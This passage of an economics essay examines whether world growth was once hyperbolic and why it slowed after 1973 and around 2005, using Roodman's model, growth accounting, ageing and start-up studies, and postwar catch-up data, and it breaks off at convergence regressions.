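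The GWP figures are population multiplied by income per person. Roodman set income per person at $400 a year in 10,000 BCE. Maddison has income estimates for only a few dates before 1500, and between those dates Roodman assumed that income rose with population. The early GWP figures therefore depend mostly on the population estimates. Roodman gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

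Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so doubling GWP raises its growth rate by 46%. In the fitted model, half of the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047, and the chance that GWP never does is about 10^−69. A reader of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's shorter account of the work, objected that explosion follows almost directly from assuming that growth depends on innovation and innovation on population. That is true once B is positive, but the model also allows B to be zero or negative, and the positive value was estimated from the data.

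| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, every tenth year after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, early figures lowered by up to 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, early figures raised up to 2.7-fold | 0.62 | 2043 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
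| Population from 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Large errors in the ancient figures barely change the projected explosion date if they all go in the same direction. Recent figures matter much more. Adding the years from 2000 to 2019 moved the median date from 2031 to 2047, so it moved later almost as fast as time passed. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could collapse as well as take off.

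For each date, Roodman refitted the model to the earlier data and compared its prediction with what came next. Growth was higher than predicted during the first century of the Industrial Revolution and has been lower since 1960. Without shocks, a path with his B that reaches infinity in 2047 has growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and 8.7% in 2026, but the IMF's figure for 2026 is 3.1%. He reposted the paper in May 2026, but its data still end in 2019.

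For population alone, Roodman's exponent B is about half of Kremer's, which makes the theory easier to believe. In the model of the previous section, with λ and σ at 1, B equals 1 minus the product of β and the land share. An exponent of 1 would mean that ideas never got harder to find. An exponent of one half fits Jones's modern β of 3 if the land share is one sixth, between Kremer's two values for that share.

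### The date of the break

The writer Scott Alexander, who credits most of the idea to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, made a popular case that the demographic transition ended the acceleration. He argues that for thousands of years the doubling time of world output fell along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century. It stopped falling around 1960, at about the same time that population left its own hyperbolic path.

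Alexander argues that the Industrial Revolution continued the existing trend and marked the point at which technology began to advance faster than population grew. Machines did the work that additional people would have done, but they could not invent new technology, so the feedback loop between population and technology weakened.

The line is straight partly because Alexander measures time as years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, and a different end date would bend it. In one chart, Hanson avoids choosing an end date by plotting growth against output instead of time, and the result looks more like a staircase.

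The timing is a bigger problem for Alexander's explanation. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) finds that population growth and the growth of output per person above subsistence both peaked when the world had about 3 billion people, in 1960. The two peaks are too close together to support his explanation, because fewer births in the 1960s could hardly have affected research before the late 1980s, and the number of young adults was still growing fast in the 1970s.

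Davidson's date of about 1880 for the end of the old loop in the leading countries works better. The growth rate of American output per person levelled off within a few decades, as the theory predicts. World growth kept accelerating until the 1960s because death rates in poorer countries fell well before birth rates, and because western Europe and Japan were catching up. Alexander himself dates Britain's departure from the trend to around 1900. The earlier date matters more for a theory about new ideas, since the leading countries produced most of the new technology.

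Even then, the explanation fits the data only loosely. Roodman points out that American population growth fell fourfold between the 1820s and the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of output per person, so the explanation depends on the temporary gains that Jones describes.

### Whether there was a trend to break

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) doubts that growth followed a hyperbola. He traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Even taken at face value, the figures give the hyperbola little support. When he estimated B from population data up to 1700, he got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes proportional growth but includes plain exponential growth. The upper end of the range is close to Roodman's estimate. B becomes clearly positive only around 1750.

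Giving longer periods more weight makes B positive earlier, but mainly because of a single figure for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. A positive B over the whole record doesn't prove much either. Garfinkel notes that a world with no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards would also produce a positive B.

Early population figures are weak evidence that growth accelerated long before industrialization. In Kremer's data, population grew 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and 0.073% a year from then to 1600, so the growth rate appears to have doubled. Both rates depend on an estimate of 170 million people in the year 1. If there were really 255 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.047%, and the acceleration almost vanishes. If there were 340 million, the growth rate fell. One database that Roodman uses gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75% for that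 year's population.

Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for years 1 to 1500 may be too noisy to use, but argued that this removes only one piece of evidence. He said that growth clearly accelerated over several centuries after 1500, where the data are better, and that three separate exponentials fit that period very poorly. He also argued that a model with more adjustable parameters needs stronger evidence to justify it. Roodman added that the real question is whether B is above zero, not whether it is 1, and Garfinkel agreed.

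Garfinkel accounts for the later centuries by suggesting that a single transition could have taken a few hundred years. Part of the population surge after 1500 came from American crops such as maize and potatoes, which Europe and China could introduce only once. He also thinks the Industrial Revolution was too local for a theory based on population size. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions, while China had roughly thirty times as many people and, by most accounts, little technological progress. Christiano considers a lead of a few centuries ordinary noise over ten thousand years.

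Garfinkel seems right about the early data, and Christiano seems right about the data that remain. The record shows that growth accelerated from about 1500 to the 1960s, but it provides little evidence on whether this was the last part of a longer acceleration or one slow jump. Most economic historians favour a jump, but they disagree about its cause, and almost any record would fit a jump that may last for centuries and have several causes.

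If Garfinkel is right, the population explanation loses its main historical support, and growth at the frontier would have levelled off even if families had stayed large. Fewer births would still slow GWP growth directly, and fewer researchers could still slow future growth, because neither effect requires growth to have been hyperbolic before 1700. But history would no longer show that growth speeds up whenever more output leads to more inventors, so the case that AI could restart the acceleration in that way would rest on growth models alone. Garfinkel still thinks at least one more acceleration is more likely than not, given the two past jumps, to farming and to industry.

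## Growth accounts of the rich economies

The long-run series show when the acceleration ended, but not which ingredient of growth weakened. For the rich economies since 1950, official statistics are good enough for growth accounting, which splits a growth rate into the contributions of labour, capital, schooling and productivity. In these accounts, changes in the population explain much of the American slowdown since 2000, but almost none of the 1973 slowdown.

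### How a growth account works

The standard method, which Robert Solow introduced in 1957, weights the growth of each input by its share of national income and counts the rest of output growth as TFP growth. Later economists accounted for schooling and experience by giving more weight to better-paid groups of workers, so an hour of work at twice the wage counts as twice as much labour.

Growth accounting assumes that employers pay for each input exactly what it adds to output, and that doubling every input doubles output (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2022, *Why is productivity slowing down?*). If firms with market power pay workers less than they add, the account gives labour too little weight, and the error ends up in TFP. TFP also includes errors in price indexes, gains from workers moving to more suitable jobs, and benefits that one firm gets from another's research. An old description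 of this residual is "a measure of our ignorance". Estimates of TFP growth for the same country can differ between databases by a percentage point, which is about as large as the slowdowns themselves.

Capital raises a further problem, because firms invest more when technology improves. Suppose TFP grows 1% a year and capital earns a third of income. If capital keeps pace with output, output per worker grows 1.5% a year. The standard method counts 1 point of this as TFP growth and half a point as the contribution of capital, although output per worker would not have grown without the technology. Jones compares capital with output instead of with the number of workers. That ratio is constant here, so he attributes all 1.5 points to technology. The standard method can therefore make a slowdown in technology look partly like a shortage of investment.

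### What kept American growth near 2%

Most accounts stop at the residual, but Jones also divides the residual into sources. US output per person has grown about 2% a year since 1950, and the ratio of capital to output contributed nothing. The rest breaks down as follows:

| Source of growth | Points a year | Where the number comes from | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | Average schooling rose by almost a year per decade, and each year raises a worker's output by 5–7% | Until schooling stops taking up a growing part of life |
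| More people in work | 0.2 | The employed share of the population rose from about 55% to 62%, as women took jobs | The share cannot pass 100% |
| Better use of talent | 0.3 | Discrimination against women and Black Americans declined | Until people's jobs match their abilities |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 | The remainder of TFP growth | The share must eventually level off |
| Population growth | 0.3 | The labour force grew about 1% a year, and each 1% adds a third of a point | As long as the population grows |

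Population growth thus supplied about a sixth of the total. Jones rounds this to 20%, and puts it at about 15% in a later summary, *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023).

The schooling and employment figures are fairly solid, but Jones calls the others a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The talent figure comes from research on barriers that kept people out of skilled work. The share of American doctors, lawyers and managers who were white men fell from 94% in 1960 to 60% in 2010. Another study finds that American manufacturing got worse at directing labour and capital to its best firms, though at least two-thirds of that decline may be measurement error.

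Jones calculates the population figure by assuming that 1% more researchers eventually raise output per person by a third of a percent, the value implied by a β of 3. If the true effect were half a percent, population growth and the rising research share would each contribute 0.5 points. Jones suspects that official counts miss much research, such as the work of starting a new kind of firm. If unofficial research was more common in the past, total research effort has grown more slowly than the official counts have, and each additional researcher has mattered more.

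Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, estimated the effect from actual research counts. Between 1950 and 2007, research effort in the advanced countries grew 4.2% a year and the stock of ideas grew 1.61%, a ratio of 0.38, which is close to Jones's figure of one third. Of the roughly 2% annual growth in American output per hour, they attribute 0.4 percentage points to schooling and other improvements in the workforce, 1.2 to the rising research share and 0.4 to population. Their research figure is higher than Jones's partly because they make no separate allowance for better use of talent.

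All the sources of growth except population growth are temporary, and schooling has more or less run out. Americans born in the 1880s had about seven years of it and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but later generations have had no more. The number of researchers can still rise a lot, since fewer than 10 million of the world's billions of people do research full-time. Jones calculates that multiplying their number by three to seven could add 0.2 to 0.4 points a year to growth for a century. If every temporary source ran out, only the 0.3 points a year from population growth would remain.

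These accounts also show how hard it would have been to keep growth accelerating. At Fernald and Jones's ratio, each additional percentage point of growth requires research effort to grow 2.6 points faster, so the first would have taken 6.8% a year instead of 4.2%. The rich countries drew an ever larger share of their people into research, but this only kept growth steady, as the demographic explanation predicts once population no longer grows in step with output.

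### The slowdown of 1973

The demographic explanation fits the slowdown after 1973 much less well. In Fernald and Jones's figures, growth in American output per person fell from 2.50% a year in 1950–73 to 1.82% in 1973–95. If a shortage of people had caused this, growth in research effort should have slowed by then, but it was still fast. Research employment in OECD countries grew 4.1% a year even between 1981 and 2003.

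Growth in the number of workers also has the wrong timing to explain the slowdown. *Demographic Origins of the Startup Deficit* (Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin, 2019) shows that growth of the American working-age population peaked only in the late 1970s, as the postwar baby boomers reached adulthood. An LSE summary of the economist Dietrich Vollrath's book *Fully Grown* suggests that by 1990 the boomers' numbers and education had raised the growth rate by about 1.25 percentage points compared with the years just after the Second World War. Population changes were thus raising output per person while productivity growth was falling. Growth in output per hour therefore probably fell by more than the 0.7 points by which growth in output per person fell.

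Even a sudden shortage of researchers would have lowered growth too slowly to explain the drop. At Jones's ratio of one third, research effort would have to grow about 2 points more slowly to reduce growth by 0.7 points, and half of that effect would have taken around a decade to appear.

Slower population growth seems to have had a delayed effect, because people start research jobs long after they are born and because schooling and research brought temporary gains in the meantime. Defenders of the demographic explanation can use this delay to support their case, but then they can't also say that demography caused the 1973 drop.

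If the reply is right, the postponed effect should appear once the temporary gains fade, which can be checked. Schooling levelled off from the 1990s, and growth in OECD research employment fell by 1.3 percentage points to 2.8% a year after 2003. By Jones's ratio, that fall would eventually lower growth in output per person by about 0.4 points. But if Chinese and Russian researchers count equally, growth in research employment slowed only from 3.2% to 3.0%, and the effect nearly disappears. The predicted slowdown therefore depends on how much of China's research produced new ideas rather than helping it catch up.

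Robert Gordon attributes the 1973 drop to a change in the kind of inventions being made, not to the number of people. As Goldin and colleagues summarise his argument, American growth in the century after the Civil War came from an exceptional cluster of inventions. Electricity, refrigerators, public waterworks and antibiotics followed railways, steamships and the telegraph, and changed nearly every part of daily life. Each of these inventions could happen only once, and those since 1970 have mostly concerned entertainment, communication and information handling, while progress in housing, transport, health and working conditions slowed. Gordon calls the whole episode "one big wave".

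Growth by period fits this picture fairly well. Fernald and Jones put growth in American output per person at 1.76% a year for 1870–1929, so the 1.82% of 1973–95 looks like a return to the earlier pace after an unusual boom. Changes in how statisticians measure prices and output account for part of the difference between growth rates before and after 1929. A smaller boom came with computers. Output per hour in American business grew 3.2% a year in 1995–2004 and 1.3% a year in 2004–15, according to Murray's *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017). In Gordon's account, factories, shops and banks became more productive by reorganising around computers, and then had little left to reorganise.

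Gordon's argument is a version of the harder-ideas explanation in which the difficulty of finding new ideas rose, because the best inventions had already produced most of their gains by about 1970. This fits the timing better than the fall in births does. But economists have no agreed way to compare the importance of inventions, and a judgement made in hindsight can fit almost any growth record. Mismeasurement isn't a good alternative explanation, because earlier studies found it accounted for less than a third of the 1970s slowdown.

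### The slowdown of about 2005

American productivity growth fell again around 2004 or 2005, before the financial crisis of 2007–08, so the crisis cannot be the only cause. Goldin and colleagues compared the decade up to 2005 with the years up to 2017 in five countries. The table gives annual growth in output per hour in per cent, and then splits the fall, in percentage points, between TFP, capital per hour and the quality of labour:

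| Country | 1996–2005 | 2006–17 | Fall | TFP | Capital | Labour quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.65 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.07 | −0.09 |
| Germany | 1.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Japan | 1.68 | 0.85 | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| United Kingdom | 2.21 | 0.45 | 1.75 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| United States | 2.62 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.71 | −0.01 |

(The American figures start in 1998, and the Japanese ones end in 2015.)

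If output per hour had stayed on its earlier trend, American output per person in 2017 would have been $12,610 higher than the actual $59,015. The end of catch-up, a leading candidate explanation for the 1973 slowdown, cannot explain this later one, because Europe and Japan had not been gaining on the United States in the preceding decade. Growth in output per hour fell to some of the lowest rates since 1900 in all five countries, so the slowdown was more than a return to normal after the computer boom.

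Lower labour quality explains almost nothing outside Germany and Britain. Capital appears to matter a great deal, but partly because of the method used. A rough recalculation, using Jones's treatment of capital and assuming that capital earns a third of income, reduces capital's contribution to the American fall from 0.71 points to about 0.25. Productivity's contribution rises from 0.91 to about 1.35.

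Goldin and colleagues then looked for causes that were large enough, came early enough and applied to enough countries to explain the slowdown. For the United States, they attribute 0.35 points to weak investment after the financial crisis and another 0.35 to longer-running investment trends, though they split the two by judgement. They attribute 0.38 points to less improvement in how labour and capital are divided among firms, 0.28 to weaker spillovers from investment in software, research and other intangibles, 0.21 to mismeasured prices and 0.13 to slower growth in trade.

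The review's estimates for the individual causes add up to 1.70 points, close to the actual slowdown of 1.61. The match is mostly luck, because the plausible ranges for those causes add up to anything from 15% to 195% of the slowdown. Similar calculations for Japan give 2.05 points when the fall was only 0.82, and for France they explain about half the fall. The causes also overlap. The review is more useful for ruling out explanations, including any large role for lower schooling, than for its list of causes.

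None of the causes on the list is demographic, but Vollrath, in *Fully Grown*, traces most of the American slowdown to demography. The two differ mainly because Vollrath explains growth in output per person, whereas the review looks at output per hour. If a larger share of the population retires, output per person falls even if everyone still at work produces as much as before.

Vollrath compares the second half of the twentieth century with the years since 2000, when growth in output per person was 1.25 points lower. Matt Clancy, in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, gives Vollrath's preferred breakdown:

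| Cause | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Slower growth in human capital | 0.80 |
| Spending moving from goods to services | 0.20 |
| Fewer workers and firms changing places | 0.15 |
| Fewer people moving to other parts of the country | 0.10 |

Human capital here includes the number of people at work, their hours, their schooling and their experience. According to a newspaper column, *Let's celebrate slow economic growth*, human capital per inhabitant rose by nearly 1% a year from 1950 to 2000 and has since shrunk by 0.15% a year. Its growth rate therefore fell by about 1.1 percentage points. Multiplying this by labour's two-thirds share of income gives roughly 0.75 points, close to Vollrath's 0.80. Goldin and colleagues note that most of the fall comes from fewer workers per inhabitant rather than less skilled workers.

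Vollrath considers this a sign of success, because families had fewer children as they became richer and now spend more on services. The four causes add up to the whole slowdown, so technology need not have slowed. Reviewers have questioned both points. The Manhattan Institute's *‘Fully Grown’ Review* puts more weight on women's entry into paid work, which could raise growth only once. Inside Story objects that workforce participation among Americans aged 15 to 64 fell by more than four percentage points between 2000 and 2020, which ageing doesn't explain and which isn't obviously a success. If participation had stayed at its 2000 level, the workforce would have been 5% larger, adding about 0.17 points to annual growth. That is a fifth of Vollrath's human-capital effect, though the pandemic probably exaggerates the 2020 figure.

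Inside Story also objects that averages over long periods lose information. Vollrath's baseline of 1950–2000 mixes the postwar boom with the weak years after 1973, while his later period includes the last years of the computer boom. Both choices make the decline in productivity growth look smaller. His figures are good evidence that changes in the workforce lowered growth in output per person after 2000, but much weaker evidence that technological progress didn't slow.

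Vollrath's explanation is demographic, but it doesn't depend on the feedback between population and ideas. A fall in workers per inhabitant would slow growth even if researchers found ideas as fast as before. This slowdown should end once the age structure stabilizes, whereas a shortage of researchers lowers growth for as long as the shortage lasts.

### Ageing

An older population might also reduce what each worker produces in an hour. Comparing older and younger places can't establish this, because young people leave places where the economy is doing badly. In *The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth*, Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2022) therefore predicted how fast each American state would age. They applied national survival rates to the state's age structure from 10 to 40 years earlier, so recent migration could not affect the prediction. They then compared economic growth between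 states predicted to age quickly and other states in each decade from 1980 to 2010.

When the share of people aged 60 and over rose by 10% (about 2.4 percentage points), output per person was 5.5% lower. A third of the effect came from fewer people in work and two-thirds from lower output per hour. Wages fell by 3.4% for workers over 60 and by 2.9% for those aged 40 to 59. Younger workers may lose when experienced colleagues retire, or fewer businesses may start in states with older populations, but the study doesn't establish which mechanism matters.

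Applied to the whole country, the estimate implies that ageing lowered growth in output per person by 0.3 points a year in 1980–2010, by 1.2 in 2010–20 and by 0.6 in the 2020s. The timing fits the later slowdown. In the 1990s, as the baby boomers passed through their most productive years, the share of older people fell in most states and productivity growth revived. In the 2000s ageing sped up nearly everywhere. The estimates also imply that ageing lowered growth in output per hour by about 0.2 points a year in 1980–2010 and 0.7 in 2010–20. The increase of half a point is nearly a third of the American fall in Goldin and colleagues' table.

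The national effect of ageing is probably smaller than 1.2 points a year, though. A comparison between states leaves out anything that affects them all equally, such as a higher payroll tax to pay for pensions or a later retirement age, which could make the national effect larger or smaller. Businesses may also open in a younger state instead of an older one, which widens the gap between the two without lowering the national total. Other evidence is mixed. Goldin and colleagues cite several studies that find no decline in individual workers' productivity with age. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that output per person grew faster in ageing countries between 1990 and 2015, possibly because firms there automated more. Later work found that the relationship turns negative when interest rates are too low to fall further, as in many rich countries after 2008. The state comparison is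 still the better test of cause and effect, and it supports some loss of productivity from ageing.

### Fewer new firms

Population growth also affects how many firms people start. In 1979, 13% of American employers were new, and by 2007 only about 10% were. Karahan and colleagues argue that slower growth of the workforce caused much of the decline. In their model, existing firms have a size that suits them, so when the workforce grows, new firms hire most of the additional workers. If the number of workers grows at rate η and a share x of firms closes each year, the start-up rate that keeps the number of firms in step with the workforce is

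start-up rate = (η + x) / (1 + η)

If 9% of firms close each year, the start-up rate is 10.8% when the workforce grows 2% a year and 9.9% when it grows 1%. Slower workforce growth also reduces closures, because it leaves fewer young firms, which close most often. Fewer firms then need replacing, so a 1-point fall in workforce growth lowers the start-up rate by about 1.3 points in the long run.

They tested this by comparing states, using birth rates from 20 years earlier and old migration patterns to isolate changes in the workforce that recent business conditions could not have caused. A 1-point fall in workforce growth went with a 1.19-point fall in the start-up rate, compared with 1.10 in a simulation of the same test. They attributed roughly 60% of the decline in start-ups to the workforce slowdown in their 2019 paper, and roughly half in the published version, *Demographic Origins of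 the Start-up Deficit* (Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin, 2024).

This is convincing evidence about the number of firms but only indirect evidence about productivity. Older firms tend to improve more slowly, so a shift towards them is likely to slow productivity growth. That shift cannot have contributed to the 1973 drop, because Karahan and colleagues estimate that the start-up rate was rising in the 1960s and 1970s.

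Peters and Walsh (2021), in *Population Growth and Firm Dynamics*, estimate how slower population growth affects economic growth itself, using a model in which new firms displace old ones. They find that slower population growth leads to fewer new firms and eventually to slower economic growth, and they keep this conclusion in the 2026 version. When they apply the model to the fall in American population growth since the 1980s, the effect on economic growth is positive for about two decades before turning negative. On that timing, the loss would have begun in the 2000s, and most of it may still lie ahead.

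## Country comparisons and the end of postwar catch-up

Growth accounts for the United States don't cover the countries where growth fell most after 1973. The drop was largest in Japan, smaller in western Europe and smallest in the United States, as we would expect if catch-up was ending. Japan had been the poorest of the three, so copying richer economies had added most to its growth, and its growth had the furthest to fall as the opportunities to copy shrank.

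### The catch-up equation

Copying a machine or a way of running a factory costs less than inventing it. The earlier rule that a follower grows faster the further it is behind can be written as

growth of the follower = g + c · (1 − y/y*)

where g is growth at the frontier, y is the follower's output per person and y* is the frontier's. The bracket is the gap, and c sets how much extra growth the gap produces.

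In the earlier example, the bonus is 0.4 points for every 10% of gap, so c is 4%. If the frontier grows 2% a year, a country at half its level grows 4%. After about 27 years, the country reaches three-quarters of the frontier's level. The gap and the bonus have both halved, so the country now grows 3% a year.

Every follower eventually grows at the frontier's rate, so catch-up can raise world growth for some decades but can't keep it accelerating. The size of the boost also depends on the followers' share of world output.

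In practice, follower countries often stop short of the frontier. In *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023) reason from conditional convergence, in which each country approaches its own ceiling and then grows at roughly the frontier's pace. The ceiling depends on factors such as schooling, laws and population growth. In the equation, y* now represents this ceiling.

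### Europe and Japan after 1950

Western Europe's growth per person in the postwar boom was about twice the long-run average of the leading economies, according to Fogel (2005), in *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth After World War II*. The country figures in Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, show how closely growth followed the starting gap. Levels are output per person with the United States at 100, and growth is in per cent a year:

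| Country | Level in 1950 | Growth 1950–70 | Level in 1970 | Growth 1970–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 2.3 | 100 | 2.2 |
| United Kingdom | 73 | 2.2 | 72 | 2.1 |
| Sweden | 70 | 3.2 | 85 | 1.6 |
| Netherlands | 63 | 3.5 | 80 | 1.8 |
| France | 54 | 4.0 | 76 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 41 | 5.3 | 72 | 1.9 |
| Italy | 33 | 5.6 | 62 | 2.8 |
| Spain | 23 | 5.4 | 42 | 3.3 |
| Japan | 20 | 8.4 | 65 | 3.4 |

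A straight line fitted to the first two columns, with levels on a logarithmic scale, accounts for 87% of the differences in growth. On that line, a country that started half as rich as another grew about 2.2 percentage points faster. After 1970, the three countries still furthest behind again grew fastest.

The fit is partly due to the choice of countries, since all nine are rich today. Only some of the countries that were far behind the United States in 1950 managed to use the opportunity to catch up. Argentina was about as rich as France that year but grew only 1.9% a year over the next two decades. India, at 6% of the American level, grew 1.7%.

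Fogel lists the reasons economists have given for Europe's success, including freer trade, good macroeconomic policy, high levels of education and weak vested interests. Two others on the list, reconstruction and a ready supply of labour, were one-time gains.

War had left output per person in 1950 about 28% below its 1940 level in Germany and 33% below in Japan, so part of their growth after 1950 was recovery. In western Europe, output per person in 1950 would have been about a fifth higher if it had grown at Fogel's long-run rate of 1.9% since 1940. Making up that shortfall accounts for roughly two-fifths of the boom's growth above that rate up to 1970. Counting from 1930 instead, to include ground lost in the depression, raises the share to three-fifths. The rest took western Europe above its earlier trend. Recovery wasn't essential to fast growth, since Italy's output per person was already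 above its 1940 level in 1950 and still grew slightly faster than Germany's.

The movement of workers off farms works in a similar way. Suppose 40% of workers farm and each produces half as much as a worker elsewhere. If the farm share falls to 15% over 20 years, output per worker rises by 16%, or about 0.7% a year, even if nobody gets better at either kind of work. The gain ends when few farmers are left to move. Britain had reached that point by 1950, which may be one reason it missed most of the boom. Manufacturing's share of employment in Japan, by contrast, did not overtake America's until the early 1960s.

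### When the bonus ran out

Western Europe's growth lead over the United States was shrinking well before European growth dropped in the 1970s. In Bolt and colleagues' figures, western Europe's output per person grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than America's in the 1950s, 1.1 points faster in the 1960s and 0.5 points faster in the 1970s, then 0.3 points slower in the 1980s. European growth stayed high in the 1960s mainly because American growth sped up.

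The equation reproduces this decline well if western Europe's ceiling was 70% of the American level and c was 11%, giving bonuses of 2.4, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1 points for the four decades. This fit is limited evidence for the equation, because the ceiling is taken from the level at which Europe stopped, between 67% and 71% from 1970 to 2010. Without a ceiling, the equation accounts for less than half of the fall in Europe's bonus between 1950–70 and 1970–90. A ceiling below 100% is plausible, though. Bolt and colleagues trace part of the lasting gap to Americans' longer hours and higher participation in work, and Europeans could not have closed that part by copying technology.

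Japan does not fit the catch-up explanation well. Its growth lead over the United States rose from 5.9 percentage points in the 1950s to 6.4 in the 1960s, even as its gap with the United States fell from 80% to 35%. The lead then dropped to 1.1 points in the 1970s. A dwindling stock of methods to copy should have slowed Japan gradually, so something else probably determined when its boom ended.

### Where the world lost its growth

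The table uses Maddison's output estimates to split the slowdown by region. Each region's contribution, in percentage points a year, is its share of the increase in world output multiplied by the world growth rate. The contributions include population growth and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Region | 1950–73 | 1973–2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 1.24 | 0.50 | −0.74 |
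| Soviet Union and eastern Europe | 0.63 | 0.00 | −0.63 |
| United States | 0.95 | 0.64 | −0.32 |
| Japan | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Latin America | 0.45 | 0.24 | −0.20 |
| Africa | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Rest of Asia | 0.47 | 0.51 | +0.04 |
| India | 0.12 | 0.22 | +0.09 |
| China | 0.23 | 0.55 | +0.32 |
| World | 4.90 | 3.05 | −1.85 |

Western Europe and Japan account for more than half of the fall, but not all of their contribution came from the end of catch-up. Their population growth also slowed, as did growth in output per person in the United States, the country they were catching up with. If output per person in both places had grown only as fast as in the United States, world growth in 1950–73 would have been about 4.2% instead of 4.9%. The same calculation for 1973–2001 changes world growth by less than 0.05 percentage points.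 The end of postwar catch-up in these two places therefore explains about 0.7 percentage points of the fall, or nearly two-fifths. Even without catch-up in these two places, world growth would have been faster in the 1950s and 1960s than in any other period on record.

The Soviet bloc accounts for another third of the fall. Output per person in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union grew 3.5% a year from 1950 to 1970 and 1.1% from 1970 to 1990, so the slowdown began long before communism collapsed. Output per person then fell by more than a fifth in the 1990s, and Bolt and colleagues put the drop in the former Soviet Union alone at about a third. The region's output per person was roughly a third of the American level in 1970, so it can't have run out of methods to copy. Central planning seems to have stopped it from using them. Maddison's end date is 2001, when the region had only begun to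 recover, and a date a decade later would make its contribution to the fall look smaller.

Latin America slowed later and for a different reason. Its growth in output per person rose to 3.2% a year in the 1970s, when governments borrowed heavily abroad. Interest rates then rose, many governments could not repay, and output per person shrank by 0.7% a year in the 1980s. At that point it was less than 30% of the US level.

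Growth per person accelerated in China and India. It rose from 2.8% a year in 1950–70 to 7.0% in 1980–2010 in China, and from 1.7% to 4.4% in India. But the two countries produced less than 8% of world output in 1973, while western Europe and Japan produced a third. World growth dipped partly because the economies running out of room to catch up were large and those starting to catch up were still small. By 2001 China and India produced 18% of world output, so their growth had a much larger effect on the world rate. *World Productivity 1996-2014* (Fernald, Esfahani and Hobijn) finds that emerging economies' growing weight offset a productivity slowdown in the advanced ones until 2008, after which world TFP growth declined.

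The world as a whole never came close to catching up with the United States. In 2010, average world output per person was still about a quarter of the American level.

### What catch-up leaves unexplained

The equation does not explain why the United States slowed, because g is taken as given. If the American slowdown of 0.6 percentage points passed fully to the follower countries, it accounts for about a quarter of the fall in western Europe's growth and a tenth of the fall in Japan's. Catch-up and recovery can explain much of the rest.

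A harder problem is that poor countries slowed too. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, give average growth per person by decade, counting each country equally:

| Countries by income | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Middle | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
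| High | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Growth in low-income countries, those with incomes below about 8% of the American level, fell by a full percentage point in the 1970s and by most of another in the 1980s, even though they still had almost everything left to copy from richer countries. The groups change from decade to decade, as countries move between them and new ones enter the data, but a fall this broad suggests a cause other than the end of catch-up.

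Such a cause could be a shock that hits every country at once, like a jump in oil prices, or slower growth at the frontier that spreads to other countries. Fernald and colleagues try to determine which kind of cause was behind the slowdown of the mid-2000s. They study the market economy, which excludes government, health, education and real estate. American TFP in this sector rose 14% in the twelve years to 2007 but only 2% in the next twelve. Statistical tests put the American break after the first quarter of 2006, nearly two years before the recession began, which counts against the most obvious common shock, the financial crisis. The lasting damage from earlier deep recessions in rich countries also shows up much more clearly in employment than in productivity. Fernald and colleagues therefore attribute most of the slowdown to a common trend, though the crisis may have added to it in some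 countries.

The European data can't separate the effects of the financial crisis from those of an earlier American slowdown. An IMF study finds that productivity gains in American industries take three or four years to show up in Europe, so a slowdown that began in America around 2005 would have reached Europe just as the crisis did. The data are also poor. Five versions of the main European productivity database give estimates of German TFP growth in 1995–2007 that range from 0.7% to 1.7% a year.

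The same reasoning applies to the 1970s. The same tests date the earlier American break to just after the first quarter of 1973, some months before the oil embargo, though no test can date a break that precisely. If methods again took three or four years to spread from America to Europe, a purely American slowdown should have reached Europe in about 1976 or 1977. But growth fell in nearly all the rich countries within a few years of 1973, which leaves little room for such a delay. The slowdown of the early 1970s therefore looks more like a common shock than that of the mid-2000s does, although in Europe the end of catch-up was already under way and added to it.

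Countries can also fall further behind. TFP in Spain and Italy fell from 85% of the American level in 1995 to 70% in 2018. Fernald and colleagues interpret this as a move towards a lower ceiling. They cite research that attributes the decline to cheap foreign money that flowed in after the introduction of the euro and was poorly allocated among firms.

### Whether poor countries now catch up in general

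If all poor countries tended to catch up, they could in time supply another boost like that of the 1950s and 1960s. Economists test for this with a convergence regression, which relates each country's growth to its starting income:

average growth = a − k · ln(starting income) + error

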